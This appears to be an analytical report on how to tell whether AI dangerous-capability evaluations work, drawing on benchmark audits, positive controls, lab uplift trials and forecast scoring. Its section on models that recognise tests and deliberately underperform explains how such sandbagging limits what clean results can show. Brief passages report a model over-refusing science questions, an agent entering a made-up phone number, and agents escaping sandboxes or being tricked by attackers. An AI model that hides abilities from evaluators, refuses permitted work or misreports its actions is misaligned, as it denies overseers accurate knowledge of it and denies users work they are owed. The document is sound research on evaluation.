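Near-miss reports like this suit agents that act on their own, because the developer holds the records. They are much less useful for evaluating whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The federal definition covers only actions that nobody instructed, so it excludes cases where a person asks a model for help and gets it. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the definition also treats an action as instructed if an attacker tricked the agent into it. A developer can count the dangerous requests its filters block, but it can't tell how far those users would have got without the filters.

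A near miss with a weapon can also go unrecognised. In 1993, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of a building in Tokyo. The strain was harmless, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. Neighbours complained to the authorities about the smell, but investigators did not establish what the cult had released until years later.

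## Can held-out tests show whether an evaluation works?

Near misses reveal little about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but evaluators can check whether their test works without waiting for a harmful event. They can try the model on a *held-out test*, made up of tasks that the developer has never seen and that weren't in the model's training data. They can also run their own test on a *positive control*, a model they already know has the ability in question, to see whether the test detects it.

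### Who writes the tasks and who sees them

Developers train models on vast amounts of internet text, which may include a published test and its answers. A model's score on that test then partly measures memorization. A held-out test exposes this error because its tasks weren't in the training data.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, writes the ARC-AGI tests, which consist of abstract puzzles and, in the third version, small games without instructions. Its testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, divides the tasks by who can see them. Anyone can download the public tasks. The foundation tests commercial models on "semi-private" tasks, which requires sending the questions to the companies' computers. Only a few trusted parties can see the fully private tasks, which the foundation keeps for a competition. The second version of the test has 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks, according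 to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

Companies must agree not to retain any data from the semi-private tasks. The foundation still expects some to leak, so it releases a new version of the test about once a year. It also disables web search, because a model that searched for help could put the questions online. Some of its donors are AI companies, but donors get no access to unpublished tasks, and staff with a personal interest in a company don't take part in decisions about testing it.

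The gap between a model's scores on public and held-out tasks roughly measures how much it gained from having seen the public ones. If a model scores 80% on public tasks and 45% on held-out tasks of equal difficulty, about 35 points of the public score probably came from having seen the tasks. But the difficulty is rarely equal. The public games in ARC-AGI-3 are harder than the semi-private ones, and when the ARC Prize Foundation verifies an outside submission, it allows the two scores to differ by up to 15 points. It allows only three points for ARC-AGI-2, where the sets match more closely. A modest gain from having seen the public games could therefore go unnoticed on ARC-AGI-3.

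Keeping a test secret doesn't make its tasks relevant to the harm. A secret exam of 500 virology questions might measure a model's knowledge accurately, but a model that does well on it could still be no use to a novice whose cell cultures keep dying. If the same people write 500 new questions, the new exam will probably have the same weakness.

Kaur found signs of this in AdvBench and a similar set of harmful prompts, HarmBench. By two measures, prompts within these sets resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real requests to chatbots. But most of those real requests were ordinary. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attackers' prompts, so nobody outside the companies can easily check how well the test sets match real attacks.

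### What the audits of 2026 found

In 2026, checks of several well-known benchmarks found that some tasks had leaked into training data and some were faulty. In one case, the score depended heavily on the *set-up*, the software that connects the model to the test.

| Benchmark | Who could see the tasks | Main fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Anyone | Leaked tasks and faulty tasks | Leaks raised them, most faults lowered them |
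| SWE-bench Pro, public part | Anyone | Faulty tasks | Some faults raised them, others lowered them |
| FrontierMath | Mainly Epoch AI and OpenAI | Faulty tasks | Too low |
| ARC-AGI-3, semi-private part | The foundation, with limited exposure to the companies it tested | Set-up | 62.7% or 99.9% for the same model |

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source software. In each one, a model must repair the code, and automatic tests check the repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Most often, the tests required a detail that the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected working repairs.

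The problems had also leaked. OpenAI had one of its models question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. Each of the three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of some problems. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, its written reasoning included a detail from the software's release notes that was not in the problem.

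The 59.4% amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so models had little room to improve without leaked answers, and a score of 95% would have been a reason to suspect leakage. Leaks raised scores and most faults lowered them, so a score could look plausible even if the benchmark had a good deal of both.

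OpenAI chose problems that its model often failed, so its audit was unlikely to find tests that accepted bad repairs. OpenAI also had an interest in the result because the benchmark ranks its models. But its conclusion has some outside support, since Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review, with a researcher making the final decisions, found that 200 of the 731 public tasks were broken, while human engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were too strict or enforced requirements missing from the instructions, and others checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass.

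The best model had scored 80.3% on these tasks, but the engineers judged only 66% of them sound. Another 9.4% had tests that were mainly too lax, so a model that passed all the sound tasks and all of these would score about 75%. The best model must therefore have passed some tasks with unfair tests or misleading instructions, through luck, a good guess or memory. OpenAI's earlier check had found some leakage in SWE-bench Pro, but much less than in SWE-bench Verified.

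FrontierMath, a mostly secret set of very hard mathematics problems, still had faults. In a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI eventually corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The errors may have gone unnoticed partly because outside mathematicians could read only a few of the problems.

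Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that all the models scored higher after the correction but ranked in much the same order. Errors of this kind barely affect a ranking. They would matter far more in a safety evaluation with a fixed threshold, because every model would look less capable than it was and a dangerous one could score below the threshold.

FrontierMath was also not held out from OpenAI, which paid for 300 of the problems and owns them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says OpenAI can see all 300 questions and the solutions to all but 50. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* describes a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems, and says most of the mathematicians who wrote them had believed that only Epoch AI would use them. There is no sign that OpenAI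 broke the agreement, but outsiders cannot easily check such a promise.

GPT-6 Astra played the same semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games in two set-ups. In the standard one, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes, and its best score was 62.7%. The other uses OpenAI-designed features that preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condense the history when it gets too long. With these features, Astra reached 99.9%, according to ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and scored 96.7% even with its reasoning setting at "none".

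OpenAI had seen the same effect a few weeks earlier (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once it could keep its reasoning and a condensed history. In the standard set-up, it had to work out each game again after every move.

The difference between the two set-ups has already misled people. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard set-up. The fair comparison was between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large gain.

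Both of Astra's scores are valid. The standard set-up is the same for every company's model, so it suits comparisons between them. The higher score is more useful for a safety evaluation, because attackers can use the features that come with a product and may build better ones. If ARC-AGI-3 measured a dangerous capability and the threshold were 80%, testing with the standard set-up would have wrongly cleared Astra, even with the games kept secret.

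### What one clean result is worth

Even when the tasks are sound and secret, the evaluation procedure as a whole can miss a real danger. To measure how often it does, evaluators need a positive control, a case where the danger is known to be present. Kaur shows how to convert that miss rate into an amount of evidence.

Suppose a procedure detects the ability in 90% of the models that have it and raises a false alarm on 10% of the models that lack it. A clean result then has a 10% chance if the model has the ability and a 90% chance if it doesn't. Because a clean result is nine times as likely from a model that lacks the ability, it multiplies the odds that the model lacks it by nine.

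Kaur measures this in *bits*. One bit is the evidence in a result that doubles the odds, two bits multiply them by four, and three by eight. A factor of nine is slightly more than three bits:

log₂(0.9 / 0.1) = 3.17

Now suppose the procedure still detects 90% of capable models but raises a false alarm on 85% of harmless ones, perhaps because the grader marks any fluent answer as dangerous. A clean result has a 10% chance from a capable model and only a 15% chance from a harmless one. Each clean result multiplies the odds by 1.5, and five in a row multiply them by about 7.6:

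5 × log₂(0.15 / 0.1) = 2.92

So five clean results from the second procedure provide less evidence than one from the first, even though both procedures detect 90% of dangerous models. The table shows how much evidence a single clean result provides for several invented procedures. The last column assumes an evaluator who started at 50%.

| Capable models detected | False alarms on harmless models | Odds multiplied by | Bits | Chance that the model is harmless |
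|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 3.17 | 90% |
| 90% | 50% | 5 | 2.32 | 83% |
| 50% | 10% | 1.8 | 0.85 | 64% |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5 | 0.58 | 60% |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 0 | 50% |

A good procedure can also greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. An evaluator who used a fixed list of prompts to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000 would need about 4,400 clean prompts to get 3.17 bits. But Kaur's 90% and 10% are illustrations, and nobody has shown that a real procedure for testing dangerous abilities does that well.

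Evaluators can easily overcount their trials. If an expert makes a hundred attempts in a day, adjusting each based on the last, those attempts count as one trial. A second trial requires a different person to start over without the first expert's notes. Even then, both experts may miss the same thing if they learned the same methods.

The detection rate is an estimate. If the procedure detects the ability in the control in nine of ten trials, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 56%. At 56%, with a 10% false-alarm rate, a clean result would provide about 1 bit of evidence instead of 3.17. Kaur says laboratories routinely build models that could serve as controls, but almost none report how often their tests detect the ability. Without that rate, a reader can't tell whether a clean result provides three bits of evidence or none.

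Some controls are hard to get. A developer building one for a biological-weapons test would have to create a model with the ability it fears or settle for a harmless substitute. If no model yet has the ability, no control is available. Giving the test to human experts can partly fill this gap. If experienced virologists fail a virology test, a model's failure on it is no reassurance. Engineers auditing SWE-bench Verified similarly identified problems that even a very capable person could hardly pass.

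### When a model recognises the test

The calculation assumes that the model under test behaves like the control. A model that detected the test and deliberately underperformed would violate this assumption.

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Kaur cites research showing that models can deliberately underperform on tests they detect. Neither source shows how often this happens with today's models in real safety evaluations.

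A model can recognise a test without underperforming on it. In the test that Anthropic modelled on its break-ins, recognising the test may have made the models look more dangerous than they would be in a real system. In a test of ability, the worry is instead that a model will do worse on purpose.

Even a moderate chance that models hide an ability greatly weakens the evidence. Kaur's better procedure detects 90% of models that have the ability and falsely flags 10% of those that lack it. Suppose half of all capable models would hide the ability whenever evaluators tested for it. A model that hides it perfectly gives the same results as a model that lacks it.

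| Clean results in a row | Bits if no capable model hides | Bits if half of them do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.17 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 6.34 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 15.85 | 1.00 |

Clean results can never give the evaluator more than one bit of evidence, no matter how many there are. The tests soon rule out capable models that don't hide their abilities, but they can't separate capable models that do hide them from harmless ones. An evaluator who started with a 50% estimate that the model was dangerous could never get that estimate below one in three.

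If a share h of capable models would hide the ability, clean results can multiply the odds that a model lacks it by at most 1/h. A regulator who wants a factor of 100 would need good reason to believe that no more than 1 capable model in 100 would hide it. More testing of the same kind can't provide that reason. Kaur makes the same point with information theory, arguing that if a model follows one strategy for every test, that strategy limits how much all the tests together can reveal.

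An ordinary positive control makes the problem harder to see, because evaluators might measure 90% detection on a model performing at full ability and apply that figure to one that may not be. A tougher control would be a model the developer has trained to conceal the ability whenever it recognises a test. If the evaluators still find the ability, for example by training the model further, they have some evidence that they could find it in other models. But a model that learned to conceal the ability for other reasons might do so in a different way.

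Keeping tasks secret helps a little, because a model that recognizes a task from a published benchmark can immediately infer that it is being tested. But a model can also infer this from an unfamiliar task that looks artificial.

### Who could hold the tests?

None of the four AI laws requires anyone to keep a held-out test for dangerous abilities. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, because Article 92 lets the European Commission, in defined circumstances, request access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission could keep secret tasks for these evaluations. The state laws let the developer choose the tests, and even if an Illinois auditor used a secret test, a poor result wouldn't necessarily affect the audit.

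Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep the tasks and control access to them. The argument for independence is stronger for dangerous abilities than for ordinary benchmarks. OpenAI examined the ARC-AGI-3 set-up because it was puzzled by its model's low score, and the two settings it found tripled the score. In a test for dangerous abilities, a low score lets the company release its model sooner and with fewer safeguards, so its staff would have much less reason to look for a setting that raised the score.

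But outsiders have trouble getting proper access. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. It misclassified science questions as dangerous requests, and Claude Opus 4.8 took over partway through. The result therefore measured Fable 5's safeguards and Opus 4.8 as well as Fable 5. To test the model alone, an outsider needs a version without those safeguards, which only the developer can supply.

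The need to keep test tasks secret can also prevent testing. Anthropic required that it keep data from the use of Fable 5, and the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on the model rather than hand over its unpublished tasks. Companies have good reasons to keep such data, since Anthropic found break-ins by its own models when it searched old records. The same dispute could stop a regulator's test. A developer and a tester could avoid it by running the tests on computers that neither controls alone and sealing the records unless an investigator needs them.

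Developers also have the advantage in expertise and money. OpenAI could afford to have at least five engineers review each suspect coding task. The ARC Prize Foundation says it is too small to test every model people ask it to. Its policy caps each run at $10,000, but its runs of Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $17,000 to $50,000 each. OpenAI funded Epoch AI's FrontierMath and got ownership of the problems in return. An independent test holder would need funding that doesn't depend on the companies it tests, perhaps from a compulsory fee.

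Dividing the work makes the most sense. The independent holder would write the tasks, keep them and publish how often its procedure detects a positive control. The developer would supply the model without safeguards, list the settings it uses in its own products and have a chance to point out faulty tasks after the test. The holder would then have to write new tasks, because the developer would have seen the old ones. For tests about weapons, a government body may be the only suitable holder, since the questions themselves could be dangerous to share.

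A regulator could use positive controls to check the holder as well. It could send the testers two similar-looking models, one of which it knew to have the ability, without telling them which. If they cleared both, the regulator would know that the procedure had missed the ability. After a few dozen such trials, it would have a detection rate that neither the testers nor the developer had chosen.

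## Can experiments and scored forecasts link test results to harm?

A positive control can show that an evaluation detects an ability, but not that the ability leads to harm. Evaluators measure the ability because they need results before the harm occurs. For similar reasons, medical researchers often track patients' blood pressure or heart rhythm instead of waiting to see who dies, and some of these *substitute measures* have misled them badly.

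### When the substitute improved and the patients died

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the wrong part of the heart. People with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors in the 1980s gave them drugs that suppressed the beats. One was flecainide, which US regulators approved in 1985 for a related condition. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, safety data had already linked the drug to new rhythm disturbances, especially in people with heart disease, and in 1987 researchers began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out whether suppressing the beats saved lives.

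CAST randomly assigned 1,498 patients to flecainide, the similar drug encainide, or a placebo. All had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, according to *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*. The researchers admitted only patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed in a preliminary phase, so the treatment worked by the substitute measure. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The researchers stopped giving both drugs in 1989 and continued testing a third, but stopped that trial in 1992 because more patients were dying on the drug.

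A smaller trial had produced the same pattern years before. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes how Cowley and colleagues gave 48 patients the drug lorcainide and 47 a placebo. After six weeks, 8% of the lorcainide patients they could still examine had severe rhythm disturbances, compared with 38% of the placebo patients. But nine patients on lorcainide had died, and only one on the placebo. Cowley's team called the drug effective against rhythm disturbances and noted that they had not designed the trial to measure survival. They ran the trial in 1980 but did not publish it until 1993.

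The extra beats did predict death, but it was a mistake to assume that removing them would remove the danger. Before relying on a substitute measure, researchers need evidence that a treatment that changes the measure also changes the outcome. An AI developer could make the same mistake. Models that score higher on virology questions may well be more dangerous, but if the developer trains a model to forget the answers, its score could fall much more than its usefulness to an attacker.

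Even a proven link may not hold for other people. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that guidelines extended the CAST result to other heart conditions and related drugs without relevant data. CAST could settle the matter only because 89 patients died within months. Nobody can run a trial that counts AI catastrophes, so researchers have to measure something closer to the harm than a test score instead, such as whether people using a model can do the laboratory work that a weapon would require.

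### Novices with eight weeks in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had only the internet. Each participant could spend up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, and received safety training but no scientific instruction.

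The participants had five tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Participants received only the goal of each task and had to work out the method and choose materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

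Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 in the internet group, who worked without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI having done anything from cutting the success rate to a quarter to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group to succeed. At the rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

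After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% chance that the true figure lay between 0.74 and 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. But the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

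The trial's results make it unlikely that mid-2025 models give novices a very large benefit. They are much weaker evidence about harm, because an attacker would have to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory and carry out the steps as one project, none of which the participants had to do. An attacker might also be more determined, more skilled, or willing to work for longer than eight weeks.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 novices a year try to build a dangerous virus and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success without AI. The expected number of successes is 0.02 a year. If AI multiplied each person's chance by 1.42, the expected number would be 0.028, with a range of 0.015 to 0.052 based on the trial's range for the multiplier. The trial estimates the multiplier only for single tasks, and it doesn't estimate how many people try or their chance of success without AI. AI might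 also increase the number of people who try.

### Why high test scores did not carry over

Before the trial, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post for METR (2026) by one of the trial's co-authors. Participants could use o3 in the laboratory, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Other studies used tasks between a quiz and laboratory work. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices problems to solve at a computer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the results of a trial of Claude Opus 4, which Hong's participants could also use. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the UK AI Security Institute had non-experts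 write instructions for recreating a virus and checked whether the instructions were feasible.

| What people did | With AI, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|
| Biology problems at a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Planning tasks with Claude Opus 4 | 2.53 times the score |
| Instructions for recreating a virus | Almost 5 times as likely to be feasible |
| A typical laboratory task | 1.42 times as likely to succeed, possibly no better |
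| The core laboratory sequence | 4 successes instead of 5 |

The studies used different people and models, so the table doesn't measure exactly how much benefit is lost between desk work and laboratory work. But the first row would have been a very poor forecast of the last.

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills people learn only by practice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) offers another, based on the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, Hong's team had counted 56 as choosing correctly, but many of the 56 had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that 27 people used the wrong fragments and four more used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could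 have succeeded, 12 did.

On the original count, 12 of 56 people (21%) managed the hands-on step, which makes practical skill look like the main barrier, but on the new count 12 of 29 (41%) did. People who chose the right fragments may also have been better in the laboratory, so the others might not have done as well even with good advice. Still, the models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a trial with the newer models could find a larger benefit.

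Nobody seems to have published results from such a trial yet. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller exercise from November, in which novices used either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3, and had five hours to plan how to recreate the 1918 influenza virus. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but a comparison between two models can't show that unless all the plans were plainly useless. The company says its laboratory trials are still at an early stage.

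RAND's study of hacking, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, had the same problem as Hong's trial. Half the participants had AI models from 2025 and half did not. Nearly all participants in both groups failed the harder of three complete attacks, and the estimated benefits of the models were mostly not significant. When a task is so hard that almost nobody succeeds, even a helpful model will make little visible difference.

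Better trials are affordable but slow. According to the METR post, Hong's trial cost $1.9 million, within the range of the larger biology benchmarks, and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The post proposes running trials about every six months to check the cheaper tests that developers run on every release, rather than to clear each model. If test scores jumped but success in the laboratory did not increase, evaluators would learn to discount such jumps.

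That plan assumes a developer can tighten its safeguards if a trial finds a problem after release. The plan fails for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't take it back.

### Work where outcomes are plentiful

Test scores are easier to compare with real outcomes in ordinary work, because those outcomes can be observed every day. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Writing code is only part of releasing software, so an evaluator who counted only code would have overestimated how much more software reached users. Virology tests have a similar limit, because making a virus takes more than knowing virology.

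Education has far more trials than biological security. Stanford's AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counts 52 studies that estimate the effects of AI on schooling, up from 20 in March. Bartanen's *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026) quotes the abstract of a randomised trial with 2,379 students at a US university, which reports that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. A test of whether the tutor could answer the students' questions probably would not have predicted the lower grades.

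The result is also a little odd, because only about 15% of the students with access used the tutor, according to Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026). If the tutor harmed only those students, their grades must have fallen by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, enough to take someone from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. Either the tutor affected students who never opened it, for instance because instructors changed how they taught, or the estimate is too high. So even with thousands of outcomes and random assignment, researchers may not know how a tool caused harm.

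Another approach is to give a model a whole real task and watch closely. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary benchmarks can overstate or understate a model's ability. A task precise enough to grade automatically is also easy to train for, so a score can be too high. A score can also be too low, because an agent may fail a task when a website's check for human users blocks it, even though the task is meant to test something else.

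As a first test, they told an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to write the app, publish a privacy policy and fill in Apple's forms, and Apple approved the app ten days later. People had to step in five times, but only once through the agent's own fault, when it forgot where it kept some login details. The records also showed that the agent had entered a made-up phone number on Apple's form, which a pass mark would have hidden.

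A success like this shows that the ability carries over to a real organisation. A single failure shows little, because an agent that succeeds in one attempt out of five will fail a single trial 80% of the time. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such tests are hard to repeat and can't rank models. It would also be irresponsible to test a model's hacking this way on live power companies, or its help with weapons on a real pathogen.

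They also warn that agents may soon submit apps to Apple in large numbers, but they give no date or probability, so nobody can score the warning.

### How to score a forecast

An evaluator could instead publish probabilities for events observable within months, either steps toward harm or signs that an evaluation had missed something. Once the forecast date has passed, anyone can score the forecasts.

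The usual method is the *Brier score*, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. For each event, p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average squared gap between them:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who always says 50% scores 0.25, and one who is always certain and wrong scores 1. The following invented forecasts are about a new model in the six months after its release.

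| Event | Forecast | Happened? | (p − o)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a way round the model's filters | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Outsiders get it through a practice network that the developer's testers could not | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| In a laboratory trial, novices with the model succeed at least twice as often as others | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| An agent running the model gets out of its sandbox during testing | 10% | No | 0.01 |
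| A security company reports a break-in by an unskilled criminal using the model | 5% | Yes | 0.9025 |

The squares add up to 1.0525, so the Brier score is about 0.21, barely better than forecasting 50% every time. Most of that comes from the break-in in the last row, and if it hadn't happened, the score would have been 0.03. One surprise doesn't prove that the evaluator is bad, but if four of twenty events forecast at 5% happened, it would be hard to blame chance.

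Evaluators also get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. An evaluator who believes an event has a 70% chance and says so can expect a score of 0.21. Saying 90% to sound alarmed or 50% to sound careful would worsen the expected score to 0.25. A statement that evaluators "cannot rule out" an event can't be scored because it gives no probability.

Evaluators could still cheat by choosing easy questions. Someone who forecasts a 99% chance that a model will answer school physics questions correctly will score well without giving the regulator any useful information. So someone else should choose the questions, and several groups should answer the same ones, because a score is hard to interpret without others to compare it with.

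Forecasts are harder to score when they prompt prevention. If an evaluator gives a 70% chance that outsiders will get past a model's filters, the developer may respond by strengthening them, which will make the forecast look wrong. The evaluator could avoid this by forecasting what testers will achieve against a stored copy of the model with its original filters.

### How forecasters of AI have done

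*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a test of this kind for Hong's trial. Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the outcome. Thirty were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate forecasts, and the rest were experts in biosecurity or virology. The table shows how many of the trial's participants they expected to complete the core tasks.

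| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Each group expected AI to help more than it did on this measure. The superforecasters came closest and the virologists did worst, though Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small. Judged against Hong's pooled estimate, however, the virologists were closer than the superforecasters on how much AI multiplies the chance of success. Their medians imply a factor of 1.3, while the superforecasters' imply a doubling. The virologists' main error was about how hard the work is for beginners.

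On test scores, forecasters have tended to err the other way, by underestimating AI progress. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025. On that one question, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1.

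In both cases the superforecasters gave lower forecasts than the experts. This made them more accurate than the experts on the laboratory trial and less accurate on the Olympiad, so they may have been more sceptical about AI rather than better at judging it. Two questions are too few to tell, so evaluators would need to score dozens, including some where the sceptical answer turns out to be wrong.

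### From common events to rare ones

Critics can object that none of this transfers to catastrophes. Someone who predicts laboratory trials well may have no idea how likely an engineered pandemic is, and their scores would lead people to trust their guess more than they should.

The survey by Parry and colleagues provides a small test of this link, because it also asked for the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median was 0.18% and the middle half ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of about 70. The best forecasters of the trial therefore gave only slightly lower estimates of the larger risk, and most of the disagreement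 remained among them.

The outbreak forecasts are almost impossible to score. If 2028 passes without such an outbreak, a forecast of 1% will get a Brier score of 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.005% will get a score of practically zero. Scoring more questions would help only slowly. If the true chance of an event is 0.1%, a forecaster who says 1% is wrong by a factor of ten, yet this raises the expected score by only 0.000081. Saying 40% when the true chance is 30% raises it by 0.01, more than 120 times as much. An evaluator could therefore get an excellent Brier score and still be very bad at forecasting rare events.

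The *logarithmic score* reduces this problem. It is −ln(q), where q is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes the tenfold error about a third as heavily as the error between 30% and 40%. But no formula can make up for a lack of events. By the rule of three, ruling out a chance above 1% would still take about 300 similar forecasts with no event.

Evaluators could at least test how well they estimate small probabilities. Over several years, they could make 1,000 forecasts of about 1% on many subjects, such as whether a given safeguard will fail this month. If the forecasts are accurate, about ten of the events should happen. If 30 did, the evaluators would know that they underestimate rare events. If ten did, regulators would have some reason to trust the evaluators' small estimates in general. The record would still be a substitute measure, because evaluators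 who forecast other events well could misjudge weapons.

Forecasters can also estimate how a test result would change the risk of a catastrophe. The institute's forecasters said that if a repeat of Hong's trial found 25% succeeding with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. In their judgement, then, a fivefold increase in laboratory success would slightly more than double the risk, but probably no one will ever be able to check this.

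After seeing the first results, they also forecast the outcome of a repeat trial, expecting 7% of the AI group to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. In a group of 77, 7% is about five people. If Rodriguez and colleagues are right about how much the advice has improved, those forecasts could be far too low, and a new trial with 2026 models would show this within months.
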